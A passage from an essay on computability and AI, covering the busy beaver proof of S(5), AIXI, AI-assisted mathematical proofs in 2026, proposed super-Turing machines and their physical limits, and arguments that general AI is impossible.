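The busy beaver function Σ(n), which Bringsjord used in his argument about human minds, has a companion, S(n), the largest number of steps that any of the same machines takes before it stops. No program can compute S(n) for every n either, because we could then find out whether any n-state machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps.

The search for S(5) began as computation in the limit, with a series of records that might or might not be final. In 1983, at a competition in Dortmund, Uwe Schult found a machine that stops after 134,467 steps. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that stops after 47,176,870:

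| State | If it scans 0 | If it scans 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

This was the right answer, but nobody could be sure. Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) is 107, predicted in 1990 that no one would ever prove the value of S(5). The proof came in 2024 from bbchallenge, an online project whose contributors are mostly programmers and students with no academic position. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works.

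A five-state machine has ten rules and 21 options for each, which makes about 16.7 trillion possible tables. (Hertel's figure of 63 trillion comes from a format with 24 options.) To avoid checking them all, the project's software starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing rule, and then makes one copy of the machine for each way of filling that rule in. Suppose the first rule is "write 0, move right, stay in A". The machine will move right for ever and never use another rule, so this one case covers all 794 billion ways of completing the table. The software also skips duplicates that differ only in the names of their states. Together, these steps left 181,385,789 machines.

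The contributors then wrote "deciders", programs that answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each one specialises in a particular type of behaviour, as Blanchard, Deka and colleagues explain in *Turing machines deciders, part I* (2025). The final proof settled the machines as follows:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Running the machine for a while and looking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets built from short blocks of symbols | 6,005,142 |
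| Closed sets built from repeated words | 6,577 |
| Closed sets that contributors supplied in advance | 40 |
| Running the machine until it stops | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine with a known proof | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

The loop decider detects machines that return to an earlier configuration or repeat the same pattern further and further along the tape. These machines and those that stopped early make up almost 97% of the total.

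A closed set is a collection of configurations that includes the starting one and none in which the machine stops. The machine's rules always lead from one member of the set to another, so the machine can never stop. The set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much simpler to describe. For example, if a machine stops only when it scans a 0 in state E, it is enough to find a simple pattern that all its configurations follow and in which the machine always scans a 1 when it is in state E. Closed sets are easy to check but can be hard to find, and some of the 40 that contributors supplied took several weeks of computing.

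None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines, so people had to analyse them one by one. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop that takes about 8.5 billion steps to repeat. Another runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and would stop only if the counters got out of sync. The last machine to be solved, Skelet #17, required almost 7,000 lines of formal proof.

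A contributor known as mxdys combined everything in Coq, a proof assistant, or program that checks every logical step of a proof. The Coq proof first shows that the deciders are correct and then runs them on all the machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. It proves that S(5) = 47,176,870 and Σ(5) = 4,098.

A blind search through all possible proofs would eventually have found each of the 13 individual proofs, because each is now a finite text that Coq accepts. Such a search would also eventually have found Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. The 13 proofs therefore don't show that human insight has to take over from computation.

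### Six states and beyond

The six-state case is much harder. There are about 33 billion machines, and some of them run for an unimaginably long time before stopping. Blanchard and colleagues give the lower bound 2↑↑↑5, a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that it is physically impossible to write out such numbers in standard notation.

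The number of unsettled six-state machines keeps falling anyway. An old version of bbchallenge's wiki page *BB(6)* (2026) gives 1,314 for January 2026, counting equivalent machines only once. The later version gives 608 for 30 October 2026 and reports that AI has helped much more with these machines than it did with the five-state ones. For seven states, bbchallenge still lists more than 15 million.

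Some of the remaining machines are "Cryptids", whose behaviour is easy to describe but for which stopping is a hard mathematical question. The best known is Antihydra. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down if the result is not whole, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even numbers. If odd and even numbers come up at random, like heads and tails, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. Nobody on the project doubts that Antihydra runs for ever, but the October 2026 page still lists it without a proof.

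Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system around the Gemini language model to study such machines. According to *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, conventional algorithms look for repeating structures in a simulation, Gemini uses those structures to propose compact arithmetical rules for the machine's behaviour, and the system proves the rules in Lean, another proof assistant. It found and proved rules for 11 six-state machines that nobody had documented before. The rules don't show whether the machines stop, so these may be new Cryptids. The system handled the problem about as well as a human specialist might have.

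Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they say they are only continuing a tradition of such predictions. These predictions have a poor record so far. For example, Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963.

At some point, though, the standard axioms of set theory will no longer be enough. The known limit was O'Rear's 748 states when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. They mention a construction that would lower it to 432 states, but it was still awaiting verification.

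### An ideal agent that no computer can run

A related worry is that perfect general intelligence might be uncomputable, and that this would rule out general AI. Marcus Hutter designed a perfect agent that is indeed uncomputable. He calls it AIξ in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and it is now usually known as AIXI.

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it chooses an action y_k and receives an observation x_k, which includes a reward c_k. It doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every program q that might be generating its observations, and gives a program of ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). A program of 10 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. If its observations so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the short program "alternate for ever" will far outweigh a longer one that alternates six times and then prints only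 0s. AIXI chooses its next action as follows, where m is the last cycle that it plans for:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{y_m} \sum_{x_m} (c_k + \cdots + c_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_1 \ldots y_m) = x_1 \ldots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to this series of actions with exactly these observations. AIXI uses the rest of the formula to plan ahead, assuming that it will also choose the best available action in every later cycle. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI, and shows how problems such as prediction, strategic games and learning from examples fit into this scheme.

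AIXI is uncomputable because of the last sum. To find out which programs belong in it, the agent has to know what each program outputs, but some programs run forever without producing anything. No algorithm can identify all of these in advance, because that would require solving the halting problem.

But Hutter also constructs a computable version, AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. So that inflated estimates can't determine its choice, the agent accepts only programs that it has proved never overestimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl is, by his measure of intelligence, at least as good as any other agent within the same limits of time and length. Each cycle takes about t·2^l steps, which is far too many in practice.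 Even for programs of 100 bits, it is more than 10³⁰ times t. AIXItl therefore shows that an uncomputable ideal can have a computable counterpart, but it isn't a plan for building general AI.

File compression is a more practical example. No program can find, for every file, the shortest program that prints it, but ordinary compression software still makes most documents much smaller. Similarly, no program can be AIXI, but we can't infer from this how close programs can get to it, or whether they can get as close as people do.

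### Finding proofs

Mathematics is probably the best test of how well computers can handle an undecidable problem, because finding proofs is one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) define the "proof discovery problem" as determining whether a given statement follows from a fixed set of axioms. This problem is semi-decidable, because a computer that lists all proofs will eventually reach a proof of the statement if there is one. Otherwise, the search never ends, and no program can recognise every such case.

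Dean and Naibo argue that settling open questions will stay difficult for computers, for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. They discuss three successes of AI in a broad sense, including a 2024 result in which a language model helped to improve a bound in combinatorics. They regard all three as brute-force searches that established logically simple statements, to the effect that an object with some checkable property exists. A search can confirm such a statement by finding the object. Proving that something holds for all of infinitely many numbers is much harder, because no finite number of examples is enough.

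AI systems did much more than this in 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November they helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof also settled an instance of the halting problem, because Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state Turing machine that would stop only if the hypothesis were false, and we now know that it runs for ever.

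In the same ten days, AI systems also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large grid, but the theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. A proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

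Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that Lean can check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even slightly better approximations than the standard methods do is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

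These cases were part of a wider trend. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the previous decade. These figures are evidence against the view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which would fit Dean and Naibo's description.

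None of this refutes the theorem that the proof discovery problem is undecidable, because AI systems have settled only finitely many statements. If a statement is independent of the standard axioms, no system can find a proof of it from those axioms. There is also no general method for telling such statements apart from those that merely have very long proofs.

But the results weaken Dean and Naibo's assumption that the theoretical classification of the problem measures how hard it is to find proofs. The classification has not changed since 2024, while many famous problems have become much easier to solve. The classification describes the worst cases, and most of the questions that mathematicians care about may not be among them.

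The proofs of 2026 also weaken premise 3. Proving deep theorems used to be the most impressive example of people handling an undecidable problem, and systems that run on ordinary computers can now do it too. So either proving such theorems doesn't require super-Turing computation, or people contribute the super-Turing part. VentureBeat reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A defender of the undecidability argument could claim that these contributions require super-Turing computation, but would then have to explain why no Turing machine could choose a promising problem or suggest a way to start on it.

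## Whether any machine could compute more than a Turing machine

The undecidability argument ends with a recommendation to pursue super-Turing computation. A super-Turing machine would be useful. For example, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture by reporting whether a search for counterexamples ever stops. Mathematicians have defined many such machines, so the idea isn't contradictory, but nobody has built one.

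### Turing's oracle

*Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, a 1939 paper based on Turing's doctoral thesis, adds one component to the Turing machine, called an "oracle". The machine can write a question on its tape and enter a special state, and the oracle then supplies the correct answer in one step. Between questions, the machine follows a table of rules like any other Turing machine. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program that decides halting is trivial, because it only has to pass the question to the oracle and copy out the answer.

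Turing assumed that an oracle's answers are correct and did not suggest how anybody might build one. Eberbach describes it as a black box that somehow has the answers. The idea is useful in mathematics whether or not oracles exist. As the article *Alan Turing* explains, it allows logicians to ask which problems a machine could solve if it could already solve some other problem. For instance, if an oracle for tiling questions would enable a machine to decide halting, then the tiling problem is at least as hard as the halting problem.

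Oracle machines can't solve their own halting problem. The proof is the same as for ordinary machines, except that the programs H and D may both consult the oracle. Eberbach points out that a stronger oracle could solve this problem, but machines with that oracle couldn't solve their own halting problem either, and so on without end.

If someone built an oracle, generative AI would benefit as much as other software, because an agent could send questions to the oracle as it now sends sums to a calculator.

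### Interaction

Eberbach, Wegner and Burgin look to interaction, evolution and infinity for computing power beyond a Turing machine's. In Eberbach's definitions, a machine gains power through interaction if it exchanges messages with a more powerful component or with infinitely many components. It gains power through evolution if it turns into a more powerful machine by changes that no program can compute. Infinity means unlimited time, memory or parts. The definitions of interaction and evolution come close to assuming the extra power they should explain, since they let the machine rely on a component or process that is already super-Turing.

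The main model of interaction is Wegner's interaction machine, which *Interactive foundations of computing* defines as a Turing machine with interactive input and output. It repeats the following cycle:

1. It receives a message.
2. It computes for a while, using any notes it has kept from earlier messages.
3. It sends a reply and waits for the next message.

Because the sender can choose each message after seeing the last reply, Wegner concluded that no finite string written on the tape in advance can represent the whole input. That is true, but an ordinary Turing machine could compute each reply from a record of the messages so far, as with Cockshott and Michaelson's recorded keystrokes.

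*Interactive foundations of computing* claims that even "interactive identity machines", which just repeat every message they receive, are more powerful than Turing machines. If somebody sends such a machine the correct answers to all halting questions, one after another, it will output them all. A telephone wire would do the same without solving the halting problem.

The machine might still receive uncomputable input from nature. Suppose a detector next to a radioactive sample records a 1 for each second in which an atom decays and a 0 for each second in which none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that if decay is truly random, the endless sequence of digits will be uncomputable with probability 1, because computable sequences are a vanishingly small part of all possible sequences. *Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind*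 uses a similar claim about quantum measurements to conclude that a quantum device can compute what Turing machines cannot.

But random digits don't solve any problem. The Encyclopedia requires, among other things, that the user of a computer can choose the question, that a rule independent of the device determines the correct answer, and that repeating the computation gives the same answer. A radioactive sample meets none of these three requirements. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Jack Copeland argues that a computer with a random element, if it can run without limit, computes something that no Turing machine can, and his co-author Oron Shagrir denies it. Shagrir's view fits the undecidability argument better, since that argument is about solving problems, not just producing unpredictable output.

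### Evolution

In Burgin and Eberbach's theory, an evolutionary automaton is an endless sequence of machines. In the simplest version, each one is a finite-state machine that reads a string of symbols and either accepts it or passes it to the next machine.

Eberbach's first example is the set of strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No single finite automaton can recognise all of them, because it would have to count arbitrarily high with a fixed number of states. The sequence uses a separate automaton for each length:

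| Automaton | Accepts only |
|---|---|
| 0 | the empty string |
| 1 | ab |
| 2 | aabb |
| 3 | aaabbb |

The string "aaabbb" passes through automata 0, 1 and 2, and automaton 3 accepts it. The string "aab" travels along the sequence for ever.

Eberbach's main theorem states that for every set of strings, some evolutionary automaton accepts exactly the strings in that set. The proof uses the same method, with one automaton for each string. Since programs are strings, the theorem covers both the set of all programs that halt and the set of those that run forever.

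Eberbach says the catch is that for undecidable sets "we cannot construct such finite automata", so we wouldn't know which sequence to use. This is too pessimistic for the set of halting programs, because a computer can run all programs side by side and add a new automaton to the sequence whenever one halts. But this sequence only confirms that programs halt and never gives an answer for the others, so we learn no more from it than from running the program.

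A sequence of automata for the programs that run forever would be super-Turing, because it would confirm in finite time that each one never halts. But no program can generate that sequence, and Eberbach doesn't describe another way to obtain it. He deliberately leaves open how each automaton develops from the previous one, so that practitioners can experiment.

Eberbach also suggests that natural evolution might have similar power if it continues forever, and considers whether life could outlast the Sun by moving elsewhere. But he agrees that finitely many generations give no extra power, and evolution has had only finitely many so far, so human intelligence is not evidence that evolution is super-Turing.

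### Infinitely many steps in one second

An accelerating machine follows the same rules as a Turing machine, but each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes half a second, n steps take 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds, so the machine completes infinitely many steps within one second. This lets it decide whether a program halts. It marks the program "runs for ever", simulates it one step at a time, and changes the mark to "halts" if the program stops. The mark is final after one second, whereas on an ordinary computer the user can't tell from the simulation whether a "runs for ever" mark will later change.

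Some accelerating programs have no definite result. If a program switches a square between 0 and 1 at every step, the rules don't determine what the square contains after one second. The halting procedure avoids this problem because it changes its mark at most once.

### An uncomputable number in a neural network

Hava Siegelmann's analog recurrent neural networks look more like current AI than any other super-Turing model does. A recurrent network feeds its own output back in as input, so it can keep computing for any number of steps. If its weights are all fractions, it can compute only what a Turing machine can. Siegelmann proved that if the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits never end or repeat, these networks can decide every problem about strings of 0s and 1s.

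The extra power comes from the digits. We can number all the halting questions and imagine a weight between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the answer to question n is "halts" and 0 if it is "runs for ever". To read the digits, the network repeatedly doubles the number. If the result is at least 1, the next digit is 1 and the network subtracts 1 before it continues. Otherwise, the next digit is 0. (Siegelmann's own encoding is more elaborate, but it works on the same principle.)

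Suppose the weight begins 0.1011 in binary, which is 0.6875 in decimal if all further digits are 0. The table compares this with a weight that is too low by 0.01:

| Doubling | Correct weight, 0.6875 | Digit | Slightly wrong weight, 0.6775 | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 1.355 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |

The error doubles each time, and the fourth digit is already wrong. To read the nth digit reliably, the weight must be accurate to about 1 part in 2ⁿ.

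This quickly becomes impossible. Suppose we stored the weight as the length of a metal rod in metres. Changing the 33rd binary digit would alter the length by about the width of an atom. Changing the 116th would alter it by less than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to stop applying. If lengths are continuous, almost every rod has an uncomputable length, but its digits are no more likely to encode the answers to halting questions than digits generated by radioactive decay.

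Digital models have the same limit. A weight stored in 16 bits holds at most 16 yes-or-no answers, and a trillion such weights hold at most 16 trillion. An ordinary program can contain any finite list of answers, so no finite precision lets a network compute more than a Turing machine can.

Noise would be a problem even if the weights were perfect. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise in its units make an analog network no more powerful than a finite-state machine. In 1999, Maass and Eduardo Sontag proved a stricter limit for common types of noise, including noise that follows a bell curve. Such a network can reliably recognise only patterns that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols, because the noise gradually erases everything older. It can't even determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

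These theorems are about networks of a fixed size that must stay reliable on inputs of every length. A digital computer with a constant rate of uncorrected errors would eventually fail too, but engineers can add more error correction for longer computations. Digital computers also never need infinitely precise numbers.

### Uncomputable inputs

The logician Martin Davis, who named the halting problem, was the best-known critic of super-Turing computation. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he objects that the weights of Siegelmann's networks are "in effect" inputs. A network that accepts arbitrary inputs can produce arbitrary outputs, which he calls "not an astounding feat". Davis was replying to José Félix Costa, who had pointed out that the strings the network reads are finite and ordinary. Costa also mentioned that, in polynomial time, these networks solve exactly the problems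 that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice. This supports Davis, since the weights serve as the advice, as they did in the endless succession of language models.

The same criticism applies to most of the other models:

| Model | Where the uncomputable information comes from |
|---|---|
| Oracle machine | The oracle's answers |
| Interaction machine | The messages it receives |
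| Evolutionary automaton | The choice of automata in the sequence |
| Siegelmann's network | The digits of a weight |

In each case, somebody would have to supply the answers before the machine could give them. Training wouldn't help, because a computer that calculates weights from computable data produces only computable weights.

Davis's criticism doesn't apply to the accelerating machine, which starts with an ordinary program and an ordinary input. The obstacle there is physical.

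### Limits on speed and memory

An accelerating machine would have less time for its 62nd step than light needs to cross an atom. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin derived a more general limit from quantum mechanics in 1998. It implies that a system with the energy of one kilogram of matter can go through at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ distinguishable states per second. A one-kilogram accelerating machine therefore could not complete its 169th step in time, let alone the infinitely many steps it would have to perform.

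A machine could instead build a smaller and faster copy of itself, which builds a still smaller and faster copy, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this design seems consistent with Newton's mechanics, but E. B. Davies, the mathematician who described it, acknowledged that atoms and quantum effects rule it out in our universe.

Memory is limited as well. According to the Bekenstein bound, a region of a given size and energy can have only finitely many distinguishable states. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, write it in the form

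$$\frac{\ln N}{D} \leq \pi E$$

where N is the number of memory states, D is the diameter and E is the energy, in units in which the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. For one kilogram in a sphere one metre across, this works out at about 10⁴³ bits. That is an enormous memory, but it is finite, so such a machine falls short even of a Turing machine.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers decide no more problems than Turing machines because an ordinary computer can simulate them. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, and each operation changes these numbers according to a fixed rule. An ordinary computer can do the same calculation to any desired accuracy, as long as the quantum computer's settings are computable. Simulating 300 qubits this way is infeasible because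 it would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, but this doesn't affect decidability, which sets no limit on time or memory.

Tien Kieu proposed a different kind of quantum device to decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is an undecidable problem. The device would be a quantum system whose lowest possible energy is zero if the equation has a solution and higher if it doesn't. The system would settle into its lowest-energy state, and a measurement would reveal the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the scheme needs infinite precision, and Kieu has no adequate test for whether the system has settled. No Turing machine can determine that in general, so the operator wouldn't know whether to keep waiting, just like somebody waiting to see if a program stops.

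### Computing near a black hole

General relativity suggests a way to complete infinitely many steps without speeding up the computer, because time can pass at different rates for different observers. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a traveller can receive signals from a computer's entire infinite future within a finite time on the traveller's watch. The physicist and philosopher Itamar Pitowsky illustrated the general idea with a mathematician who orbits the Earth while students, and then their students, check Fermat's last theorem case by case.

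Copeland and Shagrir explain how a machine of this kind would decide whether a program halts. The traveller leaves behind a computer that simulates the program and sends a signal only if the program halts. If no signal has arrived after an hour, the program runs for ever. In the most realistic version, the computer stays outside a huge, slowly rotating black hole while the traveller falls in.

This proposal faces serious practical objections. The black hole would greatly increase the energy of the signals, which might destroy the traveller. The computer might need unlimited memory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a machine running for an infinite time will malfunction with probability 1. Supporters have proposed solutions to the signal and memory problems, and István Németi and colleagues suggest that people might build such a computer one day.

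Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects defeat these schemes. Black holes slowly evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, so they don't last forever. Surrounding a black hole with radiation of the same temperature could keep it going, but the computer would be sitting in that radiation too. Over an infinite time, a particle energetic enough to destroy the computer would almost certainly hit it. The traveller would probably also burn up at a boundary inside the black hole.

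They also calculate how much time a traveller could gain in flat space, far from any black hole. A traveller who accelerates away and arrives later at the same place as the computer will have aged less than the computer. But acceleration makes empty space appear warm, which physicists call the Unruh effect. If the traveller can survive temperatures up to T, the computer can speed up, from the traveller's point of view, by at most a factor α, where

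$$\ln \alpha \leq \pi T \tau$$

and τ is the time on the traveller's watch, again in units that leave out the physical constants. This allows enormous speed-ups in principle. At room temperature, the maximum factor grows by e, about 2.7, roughly 10¹⁴ times every second. But the factor is always finite, and a computer that is faster by a finite factor still can't decide the halting problem.

Borsten and Kim's results are not a general proof that super-Turing machines are impossible. Their treatment of black holes relies partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, and they leave aside observers who consist purely of information and travel at the speed of light. Even if a black-hole computer were possible, it would tell us little about general intelligence, because people are intelligent without using one.

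### What remains open

Defenders of super-Turing computation are right that nobody has proved the physical Church–Turing thesis. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of it:

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | Whatever a physical computer computes, a Turing machine can compute |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can decide every question about how a physical system behaves |

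They conclude that all three are open empirical hypotheses, and *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) agrees that nobody knows whether any version is true.

Some mathematical results suggest that physics might not be computable. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation can turn a computable starting condition into an uncomputable result. Pitowsky replied that the starting condition is too complicated to expect in nature, and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal places.

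Another example is the spectral gap problem, which is about whether a material needs a minimum amount of energy to leave its lowest-energy state. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that the problem is undecidable. This is evidence against the super-bold version, but it doesn't provide a way to build a super-Turing machine. The proof uses infinitely large, highly artificial materials, but an experimenter can test only a finite piece. A larger piece might behave differently, and no program can compute in general how large it would have to be for the difference to appear.

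The philosopher Toby Ord compares doubts about super-Turing computation to doubts before Einstein that space could be non-Euclidean, which people held for similar reasons. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, accepts that our universe might allow it and mentions black holes as a possible example. But he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe in it, because machines built according to the known laws of physics seem to fit Turing's model.

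Davis's view seems right for the purposes of AI. The physical thesis might be false, which is a good reason to study the question but not to expect a super-Turing machine. The undecidability argument requires more than this possibility, because it implies that super-Turing processes already occur in human brains.

### Recognising a super-Turing machine

Even if somebody built a super-Turing machine, it would be hard to verify that it was one. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis imagines engineers presenting a device that they guarantee will print an uncomputable sequence of numbers. However long the audience watches, it will see only finitely many numbers, and every finite sequence is the beginning of some computable one.

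Checking individual answers has limits too. Suppose the device answers halting questions. If it reports that a program halts, we can run the program to check, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. If it reports that the program runs for ever, we need a proof, and there may not be one. So we can check only answers that an ordinary computer could also have found in principle.

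Ord replies that such a machine could exist even if nobody could verify it. Davis agrees, but thinks the machine would be less useful because it would be hard to verify.

Every physical law goes beyond the observations that support it, so the problem is not unique to super-Turing machines. If a well-tested theory predicted that a device decides the halting problem, and none of the device's answers had been found wrong, it would be reasonable to trust the device. But the theory would have to provide most of the evidence, because we would also expect a very good ordinary program to have a long record of correct answers to hard questions.

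## Other arguments that general AI is impossible

Other arguments for the impossibility of general AI don't depend on undecidable problems. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has sorted arguments for doubting language models by the kind of limit they invoke. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, distinguishes five claims:

- No Turing machine can produce human-level language.
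- A Turing machine could produce it, but would take impossibly long.
- An efficient program for it exists, but a language model can't learn it from a realistic amount of data.
- Language models are built in a way that can't represent the ability, whatever their weights.
- Producing language isn't a computation at all.

The undecidability argument makes the first claim. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments amount to the third claim, even when they sound stronger. Refuting the undecidability argument does not refute the third claim.

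### No new capabilities

Mappouras and Rossides (2025), in *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no algorithm can be general AI, as the undecidability argument does, but their reason is that algorithms lack creativity. They define general AI as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities". They claim to prove that an algorithm can demonstrate only the capabilities it had at the start, and combinations and permutations of them. They conclude that no AI can be truly creative in science, engineering, art, sports or any other field.

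Georgios Mappouras had already proposed a replacement for the Turing test. His "Turing Test 2.0" checks whether an AI can extract new, usable knowledge from the raw data it receives, according to *Irreducible Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. In another podcast, from Mind Matters (2025), he gave the example of an AI that could describe precisely in words where a clock's hands should be at half past six but could not produce the picture.

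If an image generator draws a clock showing half past six incorrectly, that reveals a flaw in the generator, not a limit on algorithms. At half past six, the minute hand points straight down and the hour hand is halfway between the 6 and the 7, 195 degrees clockwise from the top. A few lines of code can calculate these angles and draw the hands for this time or any other.

Logic gates are a better test of the general claim, because digital computers use them to do every finite calculation. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. One can argue by induction that a machine built only from NAND gates will never do anything new. The first gate computes NAND, and each added gate also computes NAND, using the outputs of earlier gates as its inputs. So however large the circuit gets, it contains only NAND operations.

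That is true of each gate, but the whole circuit can do things that no single gate does. The XOR function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and computers use it to add binary numbers. Four NAND gates are enough to compute it:

| Inputs a, b | Gate 1: a NAND b | Gate 2: a NAND gate 1 | Gate 3: b NAND gate 1 | Gate 4: gate 2 NAND gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
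| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND gates can compute every function that turns a fixed number of input bits into one output bit. We can write such a function as a table that lists the output for each possible input. For each row where the output is 1, we can use AND and NOT gates to build a small circuit that outputs 1 only for that row's input. We can then combine these circuits with OR gates, so that the final output is 1 if any of them outputs 1. We can build AND, OR and NOT gates from NAND gates alone, so NAND gates can compute any of the more than four billion functions of five input bits.

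If XOR is a new capability for this machine, the supposed theorem is false. If XOR is merely a combination of existing capabilities, the theorem may be true, but then everything a digital computer could ever do is also such a combination, which would include designing a new drug and proving the Riemann hypothesis. In that case the theorem doesn't limit what a computer can achieve, only whether we can call the achievement creative.

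An algorithm can find the right combination too, though one might object that this takes a person. *Evolution of Digital Logic Functionality via a Genetic Algorithm* (2009) describes an algorithm that started from sets of NAND gates and found the connections itself, evolving working circuits for AND, OR, XOR, NOR and XNOR. This was not a great invention, since engineers already knew these functions.

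A defender could also say that a capability is "already present" in an algorithm if running the algorithm will eventually produce it. A short training program would then already contain the ability to play chess, because running it on enough games produces a chess player. This reading makes the theorem true by definition, since it counts whatever an algorithm ends up doing as present from the start.

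People don't clearly meet the definition either. Isaac Newton developed calculus from algebra and geometry he had learned from others, and every step in a mathematical proof applies a rule that mathematicians already accept. If combinations of existing capabilities don't count, it is hard to name a human invention that does. If "already present" covers everything a system will later develop, then a newborn baby already has all the capabilities it will acquire through experience.

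Mappouras and Rossides also discuss what their result means for the origins of human intelligence, which suggests that they regard people as an exception to it. To show that people are an exception, they would need evidence that the brain does something no algorithm could, and defining general intelligence as creativity doesn't provide that evidence.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a much narrower theorem. They consider systems that try to solve instances of a task and may answer "don't know". According to the theorem, no such system can have all of these properties:

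- **Accurate:** it never gives a false answer.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assumes that it is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person can provably solve an instance, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof constructs a task around the system itself. Suppose that A is an AI system that checks programs. It answers "well-behaved" if it concludes that a program stops on every input, "not well-behaved" if it concludes the opposite, and otherwise "don't know". A trace is a complete record of the steps A took when it examined a program. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, here called G, that takes a program P and a trace T and does the following:

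1. G checks whether T is a valid record of A examining P. If it isn't, G stops.
2. G looks up A's verdict in T. If the verdict is anything other than "well-behaved", G stops.
3. If the verdict is "well-behaved", G runs P with the pair (P, T) as input and then outputs something different from P's output.

G reads a record instead of running A, so it doesn't need A to finish. The proof therefore also works for systems that sometimes run forever or make random choices.

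If A is accurate, G stops on every input. The first two steps only check a finite record. The third step could run forever only if P did, and A has classified P as stopping on every input.

But an accurate A can never give this answer. If it did, we could give G its own text and the trace of A declaring G well-behaved. G would then reach step 3 and run itself on the same input, to output something different from its own output. No output can differ from itself, so G would never finish, and A's answer would be false.

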